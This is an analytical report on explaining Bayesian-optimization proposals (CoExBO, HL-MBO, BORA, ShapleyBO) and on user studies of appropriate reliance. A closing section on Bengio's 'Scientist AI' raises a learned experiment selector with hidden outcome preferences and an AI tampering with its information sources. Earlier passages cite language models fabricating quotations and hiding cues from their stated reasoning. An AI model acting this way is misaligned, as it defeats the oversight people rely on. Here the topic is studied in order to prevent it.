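CoExBO treats the user's belief as a second prediction of the yield and weights the two predictions by their precision (one divided by the variance). Let mean and sd be the surrogate's prediction at a setting, and let mean_p and sd_p be the prediction from the user's preferences. Then

w = sd² / (sd² + sd_p²)

combined mean = (1 − w) × mean + w × mean_p

combined sd² = sd² × sd_p² / (sd² + sd_p²)

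and the score is the combined mean plus k times the combined sd. The weight w is high where the preferences are clear and the surrogate is uncertain. To make it fall over time, the software adds a term to the variance of the preferences:

sd_p² = preference variance + γ × t² × sd²

Here t is the round number and γ sets the speed of the decay. The weight w cannot exceed 1/(1 + γt²), whatever the preferences are. Adachi and colleagues set γ to 0.01, so the limit is 99% in round 1, 50% in round 10, 20% in round 20 and 6% in round 40.

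Suppose it is round 5 and the chemist likes B. The surrogate predicts 64 with an sd of 6, and her preferences translate into a yield of 72 with a variance of 9. The decay term adds 0.25 × 36 = 9, so sd_p² is 18 and w is two-thirds. The combined mean rises to 69.3 but the combined sd drops to 3.5, so at k = 2 the score is 76.3, almost the same as B's score of 76 without her preferences. If she dislikes B just as much, and her preferences translate into a yield of 56, the score falls to 65.6.

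In this example her approval adds 0.3 points and her disapproval subtracts 10.4. The formula treats her belief as data, which always reduce the uncertainty bonus. Her belief therefore works more like a veto than a vote, and it shifts the second candidate towards exploitation.

The paper's formula for converting a preference score into a yield looks wrong, or at least odd. It multiplies the score by the average of the measured yields and adds their standard deviation. In the tests on synthetic functions, the software first rescales the outcomes to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the formula returns 1 for every setting. Presumably the code instead multiplies by the standard deviation and adds the average.

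For a setting that wins a share p of its comparisons, the preference variance is essentially p(1 − p), which is highest when the setting wins half of them. It measures how split the answers are, so where they are evenly split it stays high even after thousands of comparisons. Users would often be mistaken to conclude from high preference uncertainty in a region that the software needs to ask them more about it.

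### What the no-harm theorem covers

Adachi and colleagues prove what they call a no-harm guarantee. Even if the user's preferences are always wrong, their influence disappears as the number of rounds grows, the second candidate moves towards the first, and the search converges at the same rate as the ordinary upper confidence bound. The proof assumes that the true function stays within k standard deviations of the surrogate's mean at every setting.

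The guarantee applies to long runs. Adachi and colleagues acknowledge that short-term performance may not match the standard method's, which matters to a chemist who can run only 20 experiments.

They also claim that good preferences provably reduce the shortfall from the best possible outcome in a given round. The proof does not establish this, because it divides an upper limit on one shortfall by an upper limit on the other, and the ratio of two limits does not determine the ratio of the actual values. If the shortfall is at most 5 with preferences and at most 10 without them, the actual values could still be 4 with preferences and 2 without. The proof supports only a tighter worst-case limit when the preferences are good.

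The theorem does not depend on the explanations. The guarantee would be the same if the software drew random bars instead of Shapley values, because the proof uses only the decay and the fact that both candidates come from known formulas. "No harm" therefore means that bad advice from the user cannot ruin the search in the long run. The explanations on the screen could still be inaccurate or lead the user to wrong conclusions about the chemistry.

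### Laser pulses for fusion

*Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications* adapts the same interface to inertial fusion, in which lasers compress a fuel pellet until its nuclei fuse. Five parameters describe the laser pulse. Facilities fire 5 to 10 shots a day on a few days a year, so each proposal is expensive. The system is called HL-MBO, and it mixes learned and written parts:

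| Part | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Predicted yield and sd | A transformer network trained on simulations of related tasks |
| Preference model | A Gaussian process fitted to 100 comparisons by two physicists |
| Decay of the preferences | The CoExBO formula, with γ = 0.1 |
| Score | Expected improvement, with an extra margin ξ |

In this report's terms, HL-MBO is a fixed selector with a learned surrogate. The software adds the margin ξ to the best result so far before it computes the expected improvement. A margin of 2 has the same effect as raising the chemist's best yield from 70 to 72, which switched the proposal from A to B. A physicist with a calculator can still check a score from the mean and sd, but he cannot trace them back to a kernel and a list of past shots. If the real pellets behave differently from all the simulations, the network's predictions may be confident but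 wrong.

The physicists first marked the ranges of the search space they considered promising, and the software drew pairs of pulses from those ranges for them to compare. This took them about an hour. During the run, the software offers one candidate based on the surrogate alone and one that also includes their preferences, along with heat maps of the predicted yield over pairs of laser parameters.

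The decay guarantee carries over in a weaker form. With γ = 0.1, the weight of the preferences is at most 91% at the first shot and 9% at the tenth, so they have mostly faded by the end of a ten-shot day. But the system then follows expected improvement on a neural network. The convergence theorem of Srinivas and colleagues covers the upper confidence bound on a Gaussian process, so it doesn't establish that the rule the system ends up following is sound.

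HL-MBO shows Shapley and LIME attributions side by side. LIME makes many small random changes to the proposed setting, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple model that gives the closest variations the most weight. The simple model's coefficients are local slopes. With five parameters, three quantities (score, predicted yield and uncertainty), two candidates and two methods, the physicists have 60 bars to read.

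The developers present differences between Shapley values and LIME as complementary perspectives, and the parameters on which they agree as the truly influential ones. I would say instead that the methods measure different things, so they can disagree when both are right. Suppose the chemist's yield falls by (T − 85)²/20 points as the temperature T moves away from 85 °C, and the range is 65 to 105 °C. At 85 °C, the Shapley value of temperature is +6.7, because the yield is 6.7 points lower on average across the range. The slope there is zero, so LIME would show almost no effect, even though temperature matters a great deal.

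The problem is worse for the score itself, because a proposal maximizes the score, so the slope there is zero in every direction unless a parameter sits at the edge of its range. The LIME bars for the score then depend mostly on how far the software moves away from the proposal. The bars for yield and uncertainty are more useful. At a maximum, a loss in uncertainty must cancel any gain in predicted yield from moving a parameter, so the two slopes must have opposite signs. If both slope the same way for a parameter inside its range, the search stopped before reaching a maximum.

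According to the paper, the physicists checked whether the attributions matched the known physical sensitivities of the laser parameters, then accepted or overrode the proposed shots. The paper describes this in a single sentence and gives no count or example of overrides. In the published algorithm, the expert chooses between two candidates, so overriding one means taking the other. The tests used a simulator with altered physics instead of a real laser, so no actual shot depended on the explanations. A surrogate trained on simulations will tend to reproduce the sensitivities that physicists wrote into them, so agreement with known sensitivities is a useful check for blunders but weak evidence that the surrogate is right about real pellets.

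### Laboratory software

Most laboratories use a software package rather than a research prototype, so users first need to find out which rule the package applies. The rule's name may differ from the one in the research literature. *Citrine Informatics* (2026), which describes a commercial platform for chemicals and materials, explains that the platform's names developed separately from those in the literature. The platform's name for expected improvement is "Maximum Expected Improvement" (MEI), and its name for the rule that takes the highest predicted value is "Maximum Expected Value" (MEV).

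The name of the rule partly explains a proposal. If the chemist sees MEV, she knows that uncertainty about the yield did not raise the candidate's score. But MEV also weights the predicted value by the probability that the candidate satisfies her constraints. Suppose she requires a certain purity, and the model gives A a 50% chance of reaching it and B a 90% chance. A's predicted yield of 70 then counts as 35 and B's 64 as 57.6, so the software proposes B. A display with only the predicted yield and its uncertainty would not explain that choice.

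Users also can't tell from the proposal alone which rule produced it. With a best yield of 70 and no constraints, MEV, expected improvement and probability of improvement (the chance of beating the best result so far) all pick A. The platform's paper cites a benchmark in which expected improvement was a robust default across materials problems, though no rule was best on every problem.

EDBO+, BayBE and Ax are open source, so a laboratory with someone who can program is not limited to what they display. That person can extract the surrogate's mean and standard deviation for any candidate, recompute the acquisition score and run a method like ShapleyBO on it. A chemist can do more with a few details than with a chart that has no baseline. The useful ones are the acquisition rule and its settings, the proposal's mean and standard deviation with measurement noise kept separate, and the same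 numbers for the runner-up.

### Reasons written by a language model

A sentence is easier to read than a chart with 60 bars, so several recent systems have a language model write the reasons for their recommendations. *Reasoning BO* (Yang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) uses ordinary Bayesian optimization to generate five candidates in each round, then has a language model pick three and write hypotheses with confidence scores. Yang and colleagues don't let the language model invent candidates, because it might hallucinate or reproduce benchmark answers from its training data.

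The published algorithm lists the prompt's contents as the description of the experiment, the results so far, the earlier insights and the new candidates, but not the surrogate's predictions or the acquisition scores. If these are missing, the model can explain only its own choice of three settings, and any reason it gives for the formula's choice of the original five is a guess. Other agents check the extracted knowledge with web searches, database queries and code, but a true statement about chemistry can still be the wrong reason for a proposal. The paper's main evidence is about yield, and the figures differ between the abstract (60.7% against 25.2% for traditional optimization) and the introduction (94.39% against 76.60%).

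BORA, which Cissé, Evangelopoulos and colleagues (2025) describe in *Language-Based Bayesian Optimization Research Assistant (BORA)*, uses the language model only some of the time. Two conditions decide this:

- If the best result has risen by 5% or more at any of the last few steps, or the surrogate's average sd is below 30% of the highest value seen so far, ordinary Bayesian optimization continues without commentary.
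- If progress has stalled and the average sd is above 50% of that value, the language model proposes its own experiments. Between 30% and 50%, it picks two of the five candidates with high acquisition scores.

When the model intervenes, it writes a comment on the progress so far and a list of hypotheses, each with a name, a rationale, a confidence level and a setting to test. For a hydrogen-producing mixture, one hypothesis was that combining a surfactant with L-cysteine would disperse the catalyst better and improve charge separation. The model rated its confidence in this hypothesis as high before it had any results, so the rating was based on general chemistry knowledge, not the chemist's data.

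Cissé and colleagues report that the model's reasoning can diverge considerably even with identical prompts. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now outdated model. A stronger model would probably write better chemistry, but it would still lack the scores unless someone put them in the prompt. BORA does have an exact reason available for each switch. The software could print a message built from the numbers that controlled the decision, such as "no step has improved the best result by 5% in the last seven, and average uncertainty is at 42% of its peak, so the language model will choose from five candidates."

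Compare two explanations for the chemist's proposal:

- "B has a predicted yield of 64 with an sd of 6. At k = 2 it scores 76, ahead of A at 74, because its uncertainty is higher."
- "The higher temperature should speed up the slow step of the reaction without degrading the catalyst."

The second kind of text may be good chemistry and may help her think, but a language model could write it about B whether the formula chose B for its yield, for its uncertainty or because of a bug. A language model can also write the first kind if it receives the numbers and the software checks that it copied them correctly.

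Explanations from language models need such checks. *SAE-Audit* (2026) asked two language models to predict the outcomes of clinical trials from 250 protocols and to support each prediction with verbatim quotations. Between 16% and 19% of the quotations did not appear in the protocol. To test whether the explanations were faithful, the paper also deleted the passages each one cited and measured how much the prediction changed. When the task was to predict whether a trial would be completed, a simple model that listed the largest contributions to its prediction gave more faithful explanations than either language model. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarizes related experiments in which models relied on hidden cues to answer questions but left those cues out of their stated reasoning.

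The chemist can use the deletion test to check an explanation. If the stated reason for proposing B is three good results near 85 °C, she can remove those results, refit the surrogate and see whether the software still proposes B.

Another test changes the evidence and checks whether the text changes. *DISSOLVR* (2026), a system for predicting solubility, has a language model write explanations from the predictor's evidence. Its developers compared the texts for a trained predictor with those for an untrained one, on 30 identical prompts. The texts agreed very little, which the developers take as proof that the language model follows the evidence instead of reciting general chemistry. This conclusion is too strong, because a model that wrote something different every time would also pass. The test needs a control that compares two texts written from the same evidence, which should agree closely.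 I would include it because of the variability seen in BORA.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a more demanding test that does not depend on the type of task. Under this test, an explanation is faithful if it helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. The paper argues that language models' explanations of their own answers do help. For the chemist, this would mean checking whether reading the rationale for B helps her guess the next proposal after a slight change in the data. In *Reasoning BO*, the rationale could help her predict only the choice of three from five, because a formula makes the initial selection.

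In *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (Yuh, Park and colleagues, 2026), the language model proposes families of scientific models, and a numerical program fits them and weighs them by the evidence. The software then chooses the experiment with the highest expected information gain about the families and their parameters, which anyone can recompute to check the choice.

### Refusing a proposal

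In CoExBO and HL-MBO, the user must choose one of two candidates and cannot reject both. The BORA paper leaves overriding to future work. With an ordinary package, the chemist can ignore the proposal, run a different experiment and enter the result. The surrogate uses that result in the same way regardless of who chose the experiment.

Refusing without running any experiment is less effective, because the data have not changed and the software will return the same proposal, or nearly the same one, next time. She has to give it new information that addresses her objection. If the catalyst decomposes at B's temperature, she should add a constraint. If an earlier reading was faulty, she should delete it and refit. Experts can have good grounds for an override because, as Adachi and colleagues point out, they can often recognize a noisy measurement, and they know things about a material that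 are lost when someone reduces it to a few numbers for the model.

Disbelief is a weaker reason to reject a candidate. HL-MBO's developers suggest that experts discard a candidate when its attributions clash with what they know. That makes sense if the software proposed the candidate for its predicted yield. But if it proposed C, with a mean of 50 and an sd of 10, the sd already shows that the prediction there is unreliable, and running C would help correct it. Rejecting every proposal with implausible attributions would rule out experiments that could expose the model's mistakes.

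The software could also show her what she would give up by overriding its recommendation. Choosing A instead of B at k = 2 gives up 2 points of score and 0.8 nats of information. But A is expected to yield 6 points more than B, and she may well decide that the tradeoff is acceptable.

The log should record whatever the user decides. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends noting where each candidate came from, including those from outside the fitted model. If she picked 10 of the 40 experiments herself and the log doesn't mark them, anyone who later studies the run to see how the selector behaves will unknowingly include her choices in the analysis.

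## What happens when people use the explanations

The HL-MBO paper gives no count of how its physicists used the explanations, but three other studies do report results. Chakraborty and colleagues recruited 225 people online to operate a simulated egg cooker and kept the data from the 213 who passed an attention check. Rodemann and colleagues used a second optimizer in place of a human. Adachi and colleagues worked with four battery researchers. Tuning went better with explanations in all three studies, but how much of the improvement came from the explanations is harder to determine.

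### Tuning an egg cooker

Chakraborty and colleagues wanted a tuning task that ordinary people would understand. Their simulated cooker has six quantities: the egg's mass M, its thermal properties λ, its yolk-to-white ratio r, its starting temperature, the temperature at the edge of the yolk, and the altitude, which determines the temperature at which water boils. A formula turns these into a cooking time in seconds:

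time = λ × M^⅔ × ln[r × (T_water − T_egg) / (T_water − T_yolk)]

The egg is perfect if the time is between 4 minutes 20 seconds and 4 minutes 45 seconds. Participants could change the egg's mass, which a real cook cannot do, so there were many ways to get a perfect egg.

For each egg, participants saw a table of settings recommended by Bayesian optimization, with two or three values deliberately made wrong. They had five attempts to fix them and learned after each one whether the egg was undercooked, overcooked, slightly off or perfect. Everyone practiced on a chicken egg, then cooked three eggs with only the table and three more with an explanation as well. The explanations came from TNTRules, the rule-extraction method, and listed which parameters to leave alone and the ranges for the others. A third of the participants saw the explanation as a bar chart, a third as a rule, and a third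 as a sentence that GPT-4 had written and the researchers had checked.

| | Table only (first three eggs) | With explanation (last three eggs) |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect eggs | 185 of 639 (29%) | 344 of 639 (54%) |
| Trials needed for a perfect egg | 2.39 | 1.56 (bars), 1.47 (rules), 1.72 (text) |
| "I was able to understand the AI recommendations" (1 to 5) | 3.38 | 3.92 |
| "I was able to understand how the machine works" (1 to 5) | 3.12 | 3.70 |
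| Trust questionnaire, total score | 58.6 | 61.2 |
| Mental demand (0 to 100) | 64.8 | 58.6 |

The paper also gives average success rates per participant of 32% and 59%. Since everyone cooked three eggs in each block, these averages should equal the pooled 29% and 54%, so one pair of numbers must be wrong. Either way, the success rate rose by a factor of about 1.85.

Trust rose by a statistically significant but small amount, about a quarter of the spread between participants. The questionnaire's score for the system's understandability and predictability stayed at 3.3, although participants said in the two separate questions that they understood more.

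Chakraborty and colleagues found no significant difference between bars, rules and text in success, trials, trust or task load, and they conclude that the format of an explanation does not matter. With 71 people per format, though, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 15 percentage points in success between two formats, so it could have missed smaller ones. A laboratory can still reasonably pick whichever format its users prefer.

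### How much of the gain is practice?

The block without explanations always came first, so participants had already cooked four eggs, including the practice one, and seen the result of every attempt before the explanations appeared. The researchers gave each egg different settings to prevent participants from reusing answers, but a strategy learned on one egg could still help with another. For the ostrich egg, for example, lowering only the yolk-to-white ratio, from 0.8 to 0.66, gives a perfect result under the formula. Someone who had discovered that adjusting a single slider until the result is right can be enough could try the same approach on the next egg.

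Practice could therefore account for part of the 25-point gain and part of the gain in trust. One of the trust scales that rose measures familiarity, which would rise anyway as people spend more time with a machine. A fourth group that cooked all six eggs without explanations would have shown how large the practice effect was.

Practice probably does not account for everything, because the explanations revealed much of the answer. For the ostrich egg, the table recommended a yolk-to-white ratio of 0.8, an egg temperature of 32 °C and a yolk temperature of 63 °C. By the formula, these settings cook the egg for almost nine minutes. The explanation recommended a ratio between 0.6 and 0.7, an egg temperature between 32 and 34 °C and a yolk temperature between 61 and 62 °C. Together these ranges cover 0.03% of the possible settings of the three sliders. Participants still had to search a little,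 because the midpoints give an undercooked egg (2 minutes 52 seconds).

Two of the three recommended values lie outside the ranges in the explanation, so the explanation corrected the recommendation rather than giving reasons for it. The study mainly shows that people do better when told which settings are wrong and roughly what the right ones are. That is useful to know for TNTRules, but it provides little evidence about explanations like ShapleyBO's, which give reasons for a proposal without improving it.

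### Was any explanation misleading?

The paper includes the explanations for two of the six eggs. The correct values for the ostrich egg are 0.7, 34 and 62, all within the ranges above. The other example matches the turkey egg. Its ranges are 70 to 74 for the mass and 0.6 to 0.9 for the ratio, and the correct values are 73 and 0.7. Chakraborty and colleagues describe all their explanations as truthful and did not test a misleading one.

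They also report no evidence of over-reliance, which means accepting advice without enough scrutiny. They base this on the successful results, where 55.7% of participants only tried values inside the given ranges and 44.3% also tried others. But staying inside a range that contains the right answer is sensible, not over-reliant. The figures also leave out the eggs that failed, where the harm from over-reliance would show up. Testing whether people rely too much on an explanation requires giving them a wrong one.

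### A second optimizer in place of the human

Rodemann and colleagues tested ShapleyBO on the settings of an exosuit, a garment that supports the wearer's back during lifting. Its two settings, the lifting gain and the lowering gain, control how strongly the suit helps on the way up and on the way down. In an earlier experiment, 15 healthy people had lifted a 2 kg load with different settings and said which of two they preferred, in three blocks of 12 rounds. Rodemann and colleagues turned each person's answers into a smooth surface that gives a preference value for every combination of the two gains. The optimizer then searched for the highest point on that surface, so nobody wore a suit during this test.

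Another Bayesian optimizer stood in for the human, so nobody read an explanation here either. It used the same type of surrogate and acquisition function as the main optimizer, but it had 90 data points where the main optimizer started with 3, and its k was 200 instead of 20. In each round, the simulated human could accept the main optimizer's proposal or replace it with its own.

The decision depended on the mean shares, the part of each Shapley value that comes from the predicted outcome. For each proposal, the software computed

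R = lifting gain's mean share / lowering gain's mean share

and compared it with H, the average of the same ratio over the simulated human's own proposals. It accepted the proposal if R/H was between ½ and 2. In other words, the human let a proposal through if the model and the human roughly agreed on how much the two settings matter relative to each other.

The chemist could apply the same rule to B, whose mean shares are +11 for temperature and +3 for the catalyst, so R is 3.7. If the ratio in her own proposals averages 2.5, R/H is 1.5 and she accepts B. If she thinks the two parameters matter equally, H is 1 and R/H is 3.7, so she runs her own experiment instead.

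Rodemann and colleagues compared this team with four alternatives:

- the optimizer alone
- the simulated human alone
- a team that applied the same kind of rule to the settings themselves, not to their Shapley values
- a team in which the human took over every second round

They ran 40 rounds of 10 iterations for each of the 15 people. For all 15, the team with Shapley values did better on average than all four alternatives, and for 10 of them the difference was significant. The comparison with the third team is the most informative because the two teams differed only in the information the rule used. It suggests that the shares contain information about when to intervene that the proposed settings alone do not.

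What a person would do with that information is harder to predict. The simulated human computed a ratio of two shares and averaged it over earlier proposals, which people don't do when they look at a bar chart. One extreme ratio can also change the rule's decision. Suppose that nine of the chemist's ten proposals have a ratio of 2, and that in the tenth the shares are 10 and 0.1. Her average jumps to 11.8, R/H for B falls to 0.31, and the rule rejects a proposal that it would have accepted without the tenth value. A person would probably ignore that value.

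The simulated human was also well informed. Its 90 data points presumably came from the same preference surface that the optimizer was searching, so when the two disagreed, the main optimizer, with its handful of points, was usually wrong. A real wearer or engineer can have mistaken beliefs, and the rule would then reject good proposals just as readily, because it does not account for whether the model or the human is wrong.

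Rodemann and colleagues do not claim otherwise, and they name a user study as the next step. The Munich Center for Machine Learning, where several of the researchers work, published a summary for a wider audience, *Explaining AI Decisions* (2025), that is easier to misread as reporting experiments done by engineers. The summary says that engineers could watch the explanations in real time and accept or override a configuration, and then attributes the faster results to "simulated experiments".

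### Four battery researchers

Adachi and colleagues tested CoExBO, the battery-design system that offers two candidates in each round, with four battery experts. The experts looked for the electrolyte with the highest ionic conductivity, which measures how easily ions move through the liquid. They could vary the concentration of the lithium salt and two mixing ratios of the solvents. One task used a well-known mixture with ethylene carbonate. The other used methyl acetate in its place, and none of the four knew that mixture. The experiments were again simulated on a computer, which returned values from a curve fitted to published measurements and added random noise.

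Adachi and colleagues compared the full system with eight alternatives over about 40 trials:

- random selection
- manual search by the expert
- sampling from the expert's initial preferences
- the ordinary upper confidence bound
- three published methods for combining human knowledge with Bayesian optimization
- CoExBO itself without the explanations

CoExBO found good mixtures faster than the other methods without the explanations, and even faster with them. On both mixtures, the researchers picked the better of the two candidates more often when they had explanations. The difference was clearest late in the run, when the two candidates are nearly identical and choosing is harder. Their accuracy stayed stable with explanations and fluctuated a lot without them. The explanations added almost no time to each round.

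This is the best evidence so far that explanations of Bayesian optimization help experts, but it is limited. The paper gives the accuracies only in charts, where the shaded bands show one standard error around the average of four people. The acknowledgements thank only two people for taking part, so the other two may have been authors. The same four people appear to have worked with and without explanations, and the paper does not give the order, so the effect of the explanations could be mixed with the effect of practice, as it is in the egg study.

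It is also unclear which part of the display helped. Besides the maps and the Shapley values, Adachi and colleagues count the message after each experiment as an explanation. That message is feedback, which usually helps people get better at a task. If the version without explanations also lacked the message, the Shapley values may have contributed less than the paper suggests.

The paper briefly describes two participants, one who at first relied heavily on the optimizer's suggestions (automation bias) and one who kept following personal preferences even after the surrogate had improved. Adachi and colleagues cite earlier research in which explaining the process and holding people accountable for their accuracy reduced automation bias. They note that CoExBO does both, but they do not measure whether the bias shrank. They also noticed that the experts tended to expect the surrogate and its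 explanations to provide an "oracle" understanding of the whole scientific process, although a surrogate in this setting has only a few dozen data points.

### Better tuning is not error detection

Explanations can help a person tune faster and trust the software more without making them any better at spotting a bad proposal. Suppose the chemist's software makes 40 proposals, 4 of them faulty because of a bug. Without explanations, she accepts 27 of the 36 good ones and 2 of the 4 faulty ones, and replaces the rest with her own somewhat weaker ideas. When the software adds a bar chart to each proposal, she finds the charts so convincing that she accepts all 40. Her yield climbs sooner because she runs 36 of the good proposals instead of 27, and she reports more trust, but she no longer catches the two faulty proposals she rejected before.

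Researchers use "appropriate reliance" to mean accepting advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. To measure it, a study has to include wrong advice and count the two cases separately. None of the three studies gave a person a faulty selector. The egg study had wrong recommendations but only correct explanations, and the exosuit test had no human participants. CoExBO's selection accuracy comes closest to measuring appropriate reliance, since one of the two candidates is always worse, but both came from formulas that worked as intended.

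Bayesian optimization also makes faults hard to notice from results alone. If a navigation app sends a driver into a dead end, the driver knows the app was wrong. But when the chemist runs C and gets a yield of 50%, the surrogate predicted exactly that yield, and a working selector with k = 5 would have proposed the same experiment, so she cannot tell from the disappointing result whether the selector was exploring or broken.

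### Evidence from other kinds of advice

Many studies outside optimization have measured appropriate reliance directly. Participants judge single cases, such as a price or a puzzle, so the results apply only roughly to someone steering a run of forty experiments. These studies are still the best available evidence on how explanations affect people's judgment.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) ran a pre-registered experiment in which 240 people judged used-car prices with the help of an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Written explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, but people overrode wrong advice in about 38% to 40% of cases with or without explanations. Because three-quarters of the advice was correct, the extra acceptance of correct advice adds about 3.5 points to overall accuracy. A study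 that reported only accuracy would therefore have counted the explanations as a success, even though they did not make people better at recognizing errors.

Some participants also saw the two assessments behind the advice, one based on the car's photos and one on its specifications. They followed the advice more often when the two agreed, and behaved as if they had not seen the assessments when the two disagreed. But Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed, so agreement was no evidence that the advice was right. The same caution applies to agreement between the Shapley values and the LIME attributions in HL-MBO, because both methods explain the same surrogate and can agree about a wrong prediction.

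Other recent experiments found much the same:

- In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied on the AI more when it gave explanations, but the increase came largely from cases where it was wrong, and their accuracy did not meaningfully change.
- In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solved visual puzzles, first with the AI's answer and then with an explanation as well. When the answer was wrong, they got 33.67% right both before and after reading the explanation. When it was right, their accuracy slipped from 64.81% to 62.04%, a change too small to mean much.
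- In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explanations made no difference to over-reliance, yet people rated them as more helpful than no explanation.

The last result matters to anyone who evaluates a laboratory tool with a questionnaire, because users can find an explanation helpful even when it has not changed how well they catch mistakes.

People can partly tell when the AI is wrong, though. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people gave up their own answer for the AI's 48% of the time when the AI was right and 34% of the time when it was wrong, so they still accepted many wrong answers and rejected many correct ones.

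Mishra and colleagues also summarize two meta-analyses. One found that AI assistance improved people's performance but that adding explanations to the predictions did not improve it further. The other covered 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

### When the model is bad and the explanation is accurate

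Explanations of a faulty selector could be correct in every detail and still hide the fault. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, by Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), tested something close to this. They built a model of whether law graduates will pass the bar exam, which predicts that Black men fail and everyone else passes. The model is right 93.7% of the time, but only because most candidates pass. Predicting "pass" for everyone would be right 94.8% of the time.

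In one study, 83 online participants each saw eight candidates along with the model's predictions. One group saw little more than the candidate's profile and the decision. A second group also saw accuracy statistics. A third group saw all of this plus charts comparing the candidate with others and short profiles of similar candidates. All the information was accurate, but none of it explained how the model made its decisions.

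The group that saw the most information agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, against 69.5% for the others. Following the model accounted for 89.3% of its mistakes, against 75.3% of the others'. Its average trust score was 25.3, compared with 16.8 for the group that saw the least information. In the group that saw the least, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, and fewer did in the other two. Nobody worked out the model's rule.

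The study was small, and Correll and colleagues deliberately left out the information that would have made the model's flaw obvious. A Shapley chart with race and gender as the only bars would have shown it immediately. The result shows that accurate extra detail can make people less likely to notice a flaw, but not that good explanations fail. A Bayesian optimization screen has plenty of such detail, including maps of the surrogate, a table of past experiments, and a fidelity of 0.99 next to a list of rules. All of this describes the surrogate, so it would not reveal a fault in the acquisition function or in the search for its maximum, yet it may reassure the chemist more than an empty screen would.

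### Explanations that people can check

The clearest positive result comes from *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), which studied experts in a question-answering task as they worked with an AI. When an explanation pointed to specific evidence in the question, such as a particular clue, people were 12% more likely to switch answers appropriately. The AI misled these experts in only 1.7% of opportunities, and they missed its good advice in 3.9%. The paper recommends that explanations refer to things the reader can see instead of offering abstract reasoning.

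Expertise could explain much of this, but so could being able to check the explanations. Readers can see whether a clue is in the question, and an expert can judge in seconds whether it supports the answer. Mishra and colleagues cite earlier work in which people's reliance depended more on whether they could verify a claim than on whether they had an explanation. They also cite an experiment in which inconsistencies within an explanation made people rely less on wrong answers in particular. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, one participant reported spotting errors in the AI's logic by reading the explanations, although the averages showed no effect.

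The chemist can check the claim "three runs near 85 °C gave more than 65%" by looking up the runs, and she may remember that the heater was faulty during one of them. To check "temperature contributes +11", she would need the surrogate, the baseline and some code. The score of a fixed selector falls in between, because she can recompute it if the screen shows the mean, the standard deviation and k, and a mismatch would reveal a bug.

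Mishra and colleagues mention a method called cognitive forcing, which also reduces over-reliance by making it harder to accept advice without thinking, though it takes more effort. A laboratory could do this by asking the chemist to write down her own choice and the yield she expects before the software shows its proposal. That would take a few minutes, which is short compared with an experiment that lasts a day.

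Researchers could repeat the egg cooker study to test how people respond to a wrong explanation of Bayesian optimization. This would be inexpensive, since the original participants received $3.70 each, less than $850 in total. The researchers could tell some people to keep the ostrich egg's yolk-to-white ratio between 0.8 and 0.9, with the other ranges unchanged. Every setting inside these ranges cooks the egg for at least seven minutes, so these participants would repeatedly see "overcooked", and the researchers could count how many attempts they made before leaving the ranges.

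A test with a faulty selector would be closer to the chemist's situation, but the fault must not produce obviously bad results immediately. One candidate is an upper confidence bound with k mistakenly set to zero. Each proposal would have a good predicted yield, and the results would look fine for a while, but the run would settle on a minor peak. In every round, ShapleyBO's chart would show a mean part for each parameter and no uncertainty part. The researchers could then ask people what the selector was doing and compare the answers of those who had the chart with the answers of those who saw only the settings.

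## Testing whether a selector is seeking information

A chemist whose selector has the wrong objective loses a few weeks and some catalyst. The stakes are higher for some AI safety researchers, who want to build systems that predict and advise without having goals of their own. Such a system would still have to suggest experiments.

### Advice from a system without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) describes a "Scientist AI" with two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the observations so far, and an inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability of any answer to a question. The paper defines a system as goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in the world to another, all else being equal, as a chess program prefers winning to losing. The Scientist AI should have no such preference. LawZero, the organization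 developing the system, compares it on its *Research* page to an ideal scientist who understands the laws of nature but has no stake in how things turn out.

The system proposes experiments that should help to tell competing theories apart, and humans run them. Suppose two theories of the chemist's reaction are equally probable, and an experiment has a 90% chance of yielding more than 60% under the first theory and a 10% chance under the second. Running it would provide, on average, 0.37 nats of information about which theory is right, out of a possible 0.69.

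There are too many possible experiments to score one by one, so the plan is to train two networks. One estimates the information gain of an experiment, and it learns from simulated examples:

1. Draw a candidate experiment.
2. Draw a theory from those that fit the data.
3. Draw a result that this theory predicts for the experiment.
4. Record the logarithm of how much more probable the result is under this theory than on average over all the theories.

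The information gain is the average of these logarithms. In the example, a yield above 60% under the first theory gives ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59, a yield below 60% gives ln(0.1/0.5) = −1.61, and the weighted average is 0.37. The second network generates experiments and learns to propose those with higher estimated gain more often.

The generator is therefore a learned selector, and no one can read its aim from a formula. If training left it with a tendency to propose experiments that give particular results, the system would have a preference about outcomes. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* also warns that an AI designing experiments might tamper with the sources of its information, and proposes to rule out such plans when defining the experiment. The Scientist AI itself would screen proposals for danger, which is necessary because a system with no preference among results may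 still rank a harmful experiment first if the result would be informative.

In a later paper from the same group, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) are stricter about selection. They prove a safety bound for the predictor alone, under assumptions they list, and require every choice made outside the predictor to follow "explicit, audited criteria". A trained generator would not meet that requirement by itself because its criteria are in its weights, so someone would have to check what it selects for.

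### Three aims that look alike

"Seeking information" can mean learning the whole function, so that the chemist could predict the yield anywhere. It can also mean learning where the optimum is, which makes most of the function irrelevant. A third aim is to obtain good outcomes, and a selector with this aim gathers information only when that helps it do so. The chemist's three candidates show how much these aims differ. The table assumes that their yields are uncorrelated, that the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 2, and that the best setting is one of the three.

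| Candidate | Mean | sd | Gain about the function (nats) | Gain about which is best (nats) | Expected improvement |
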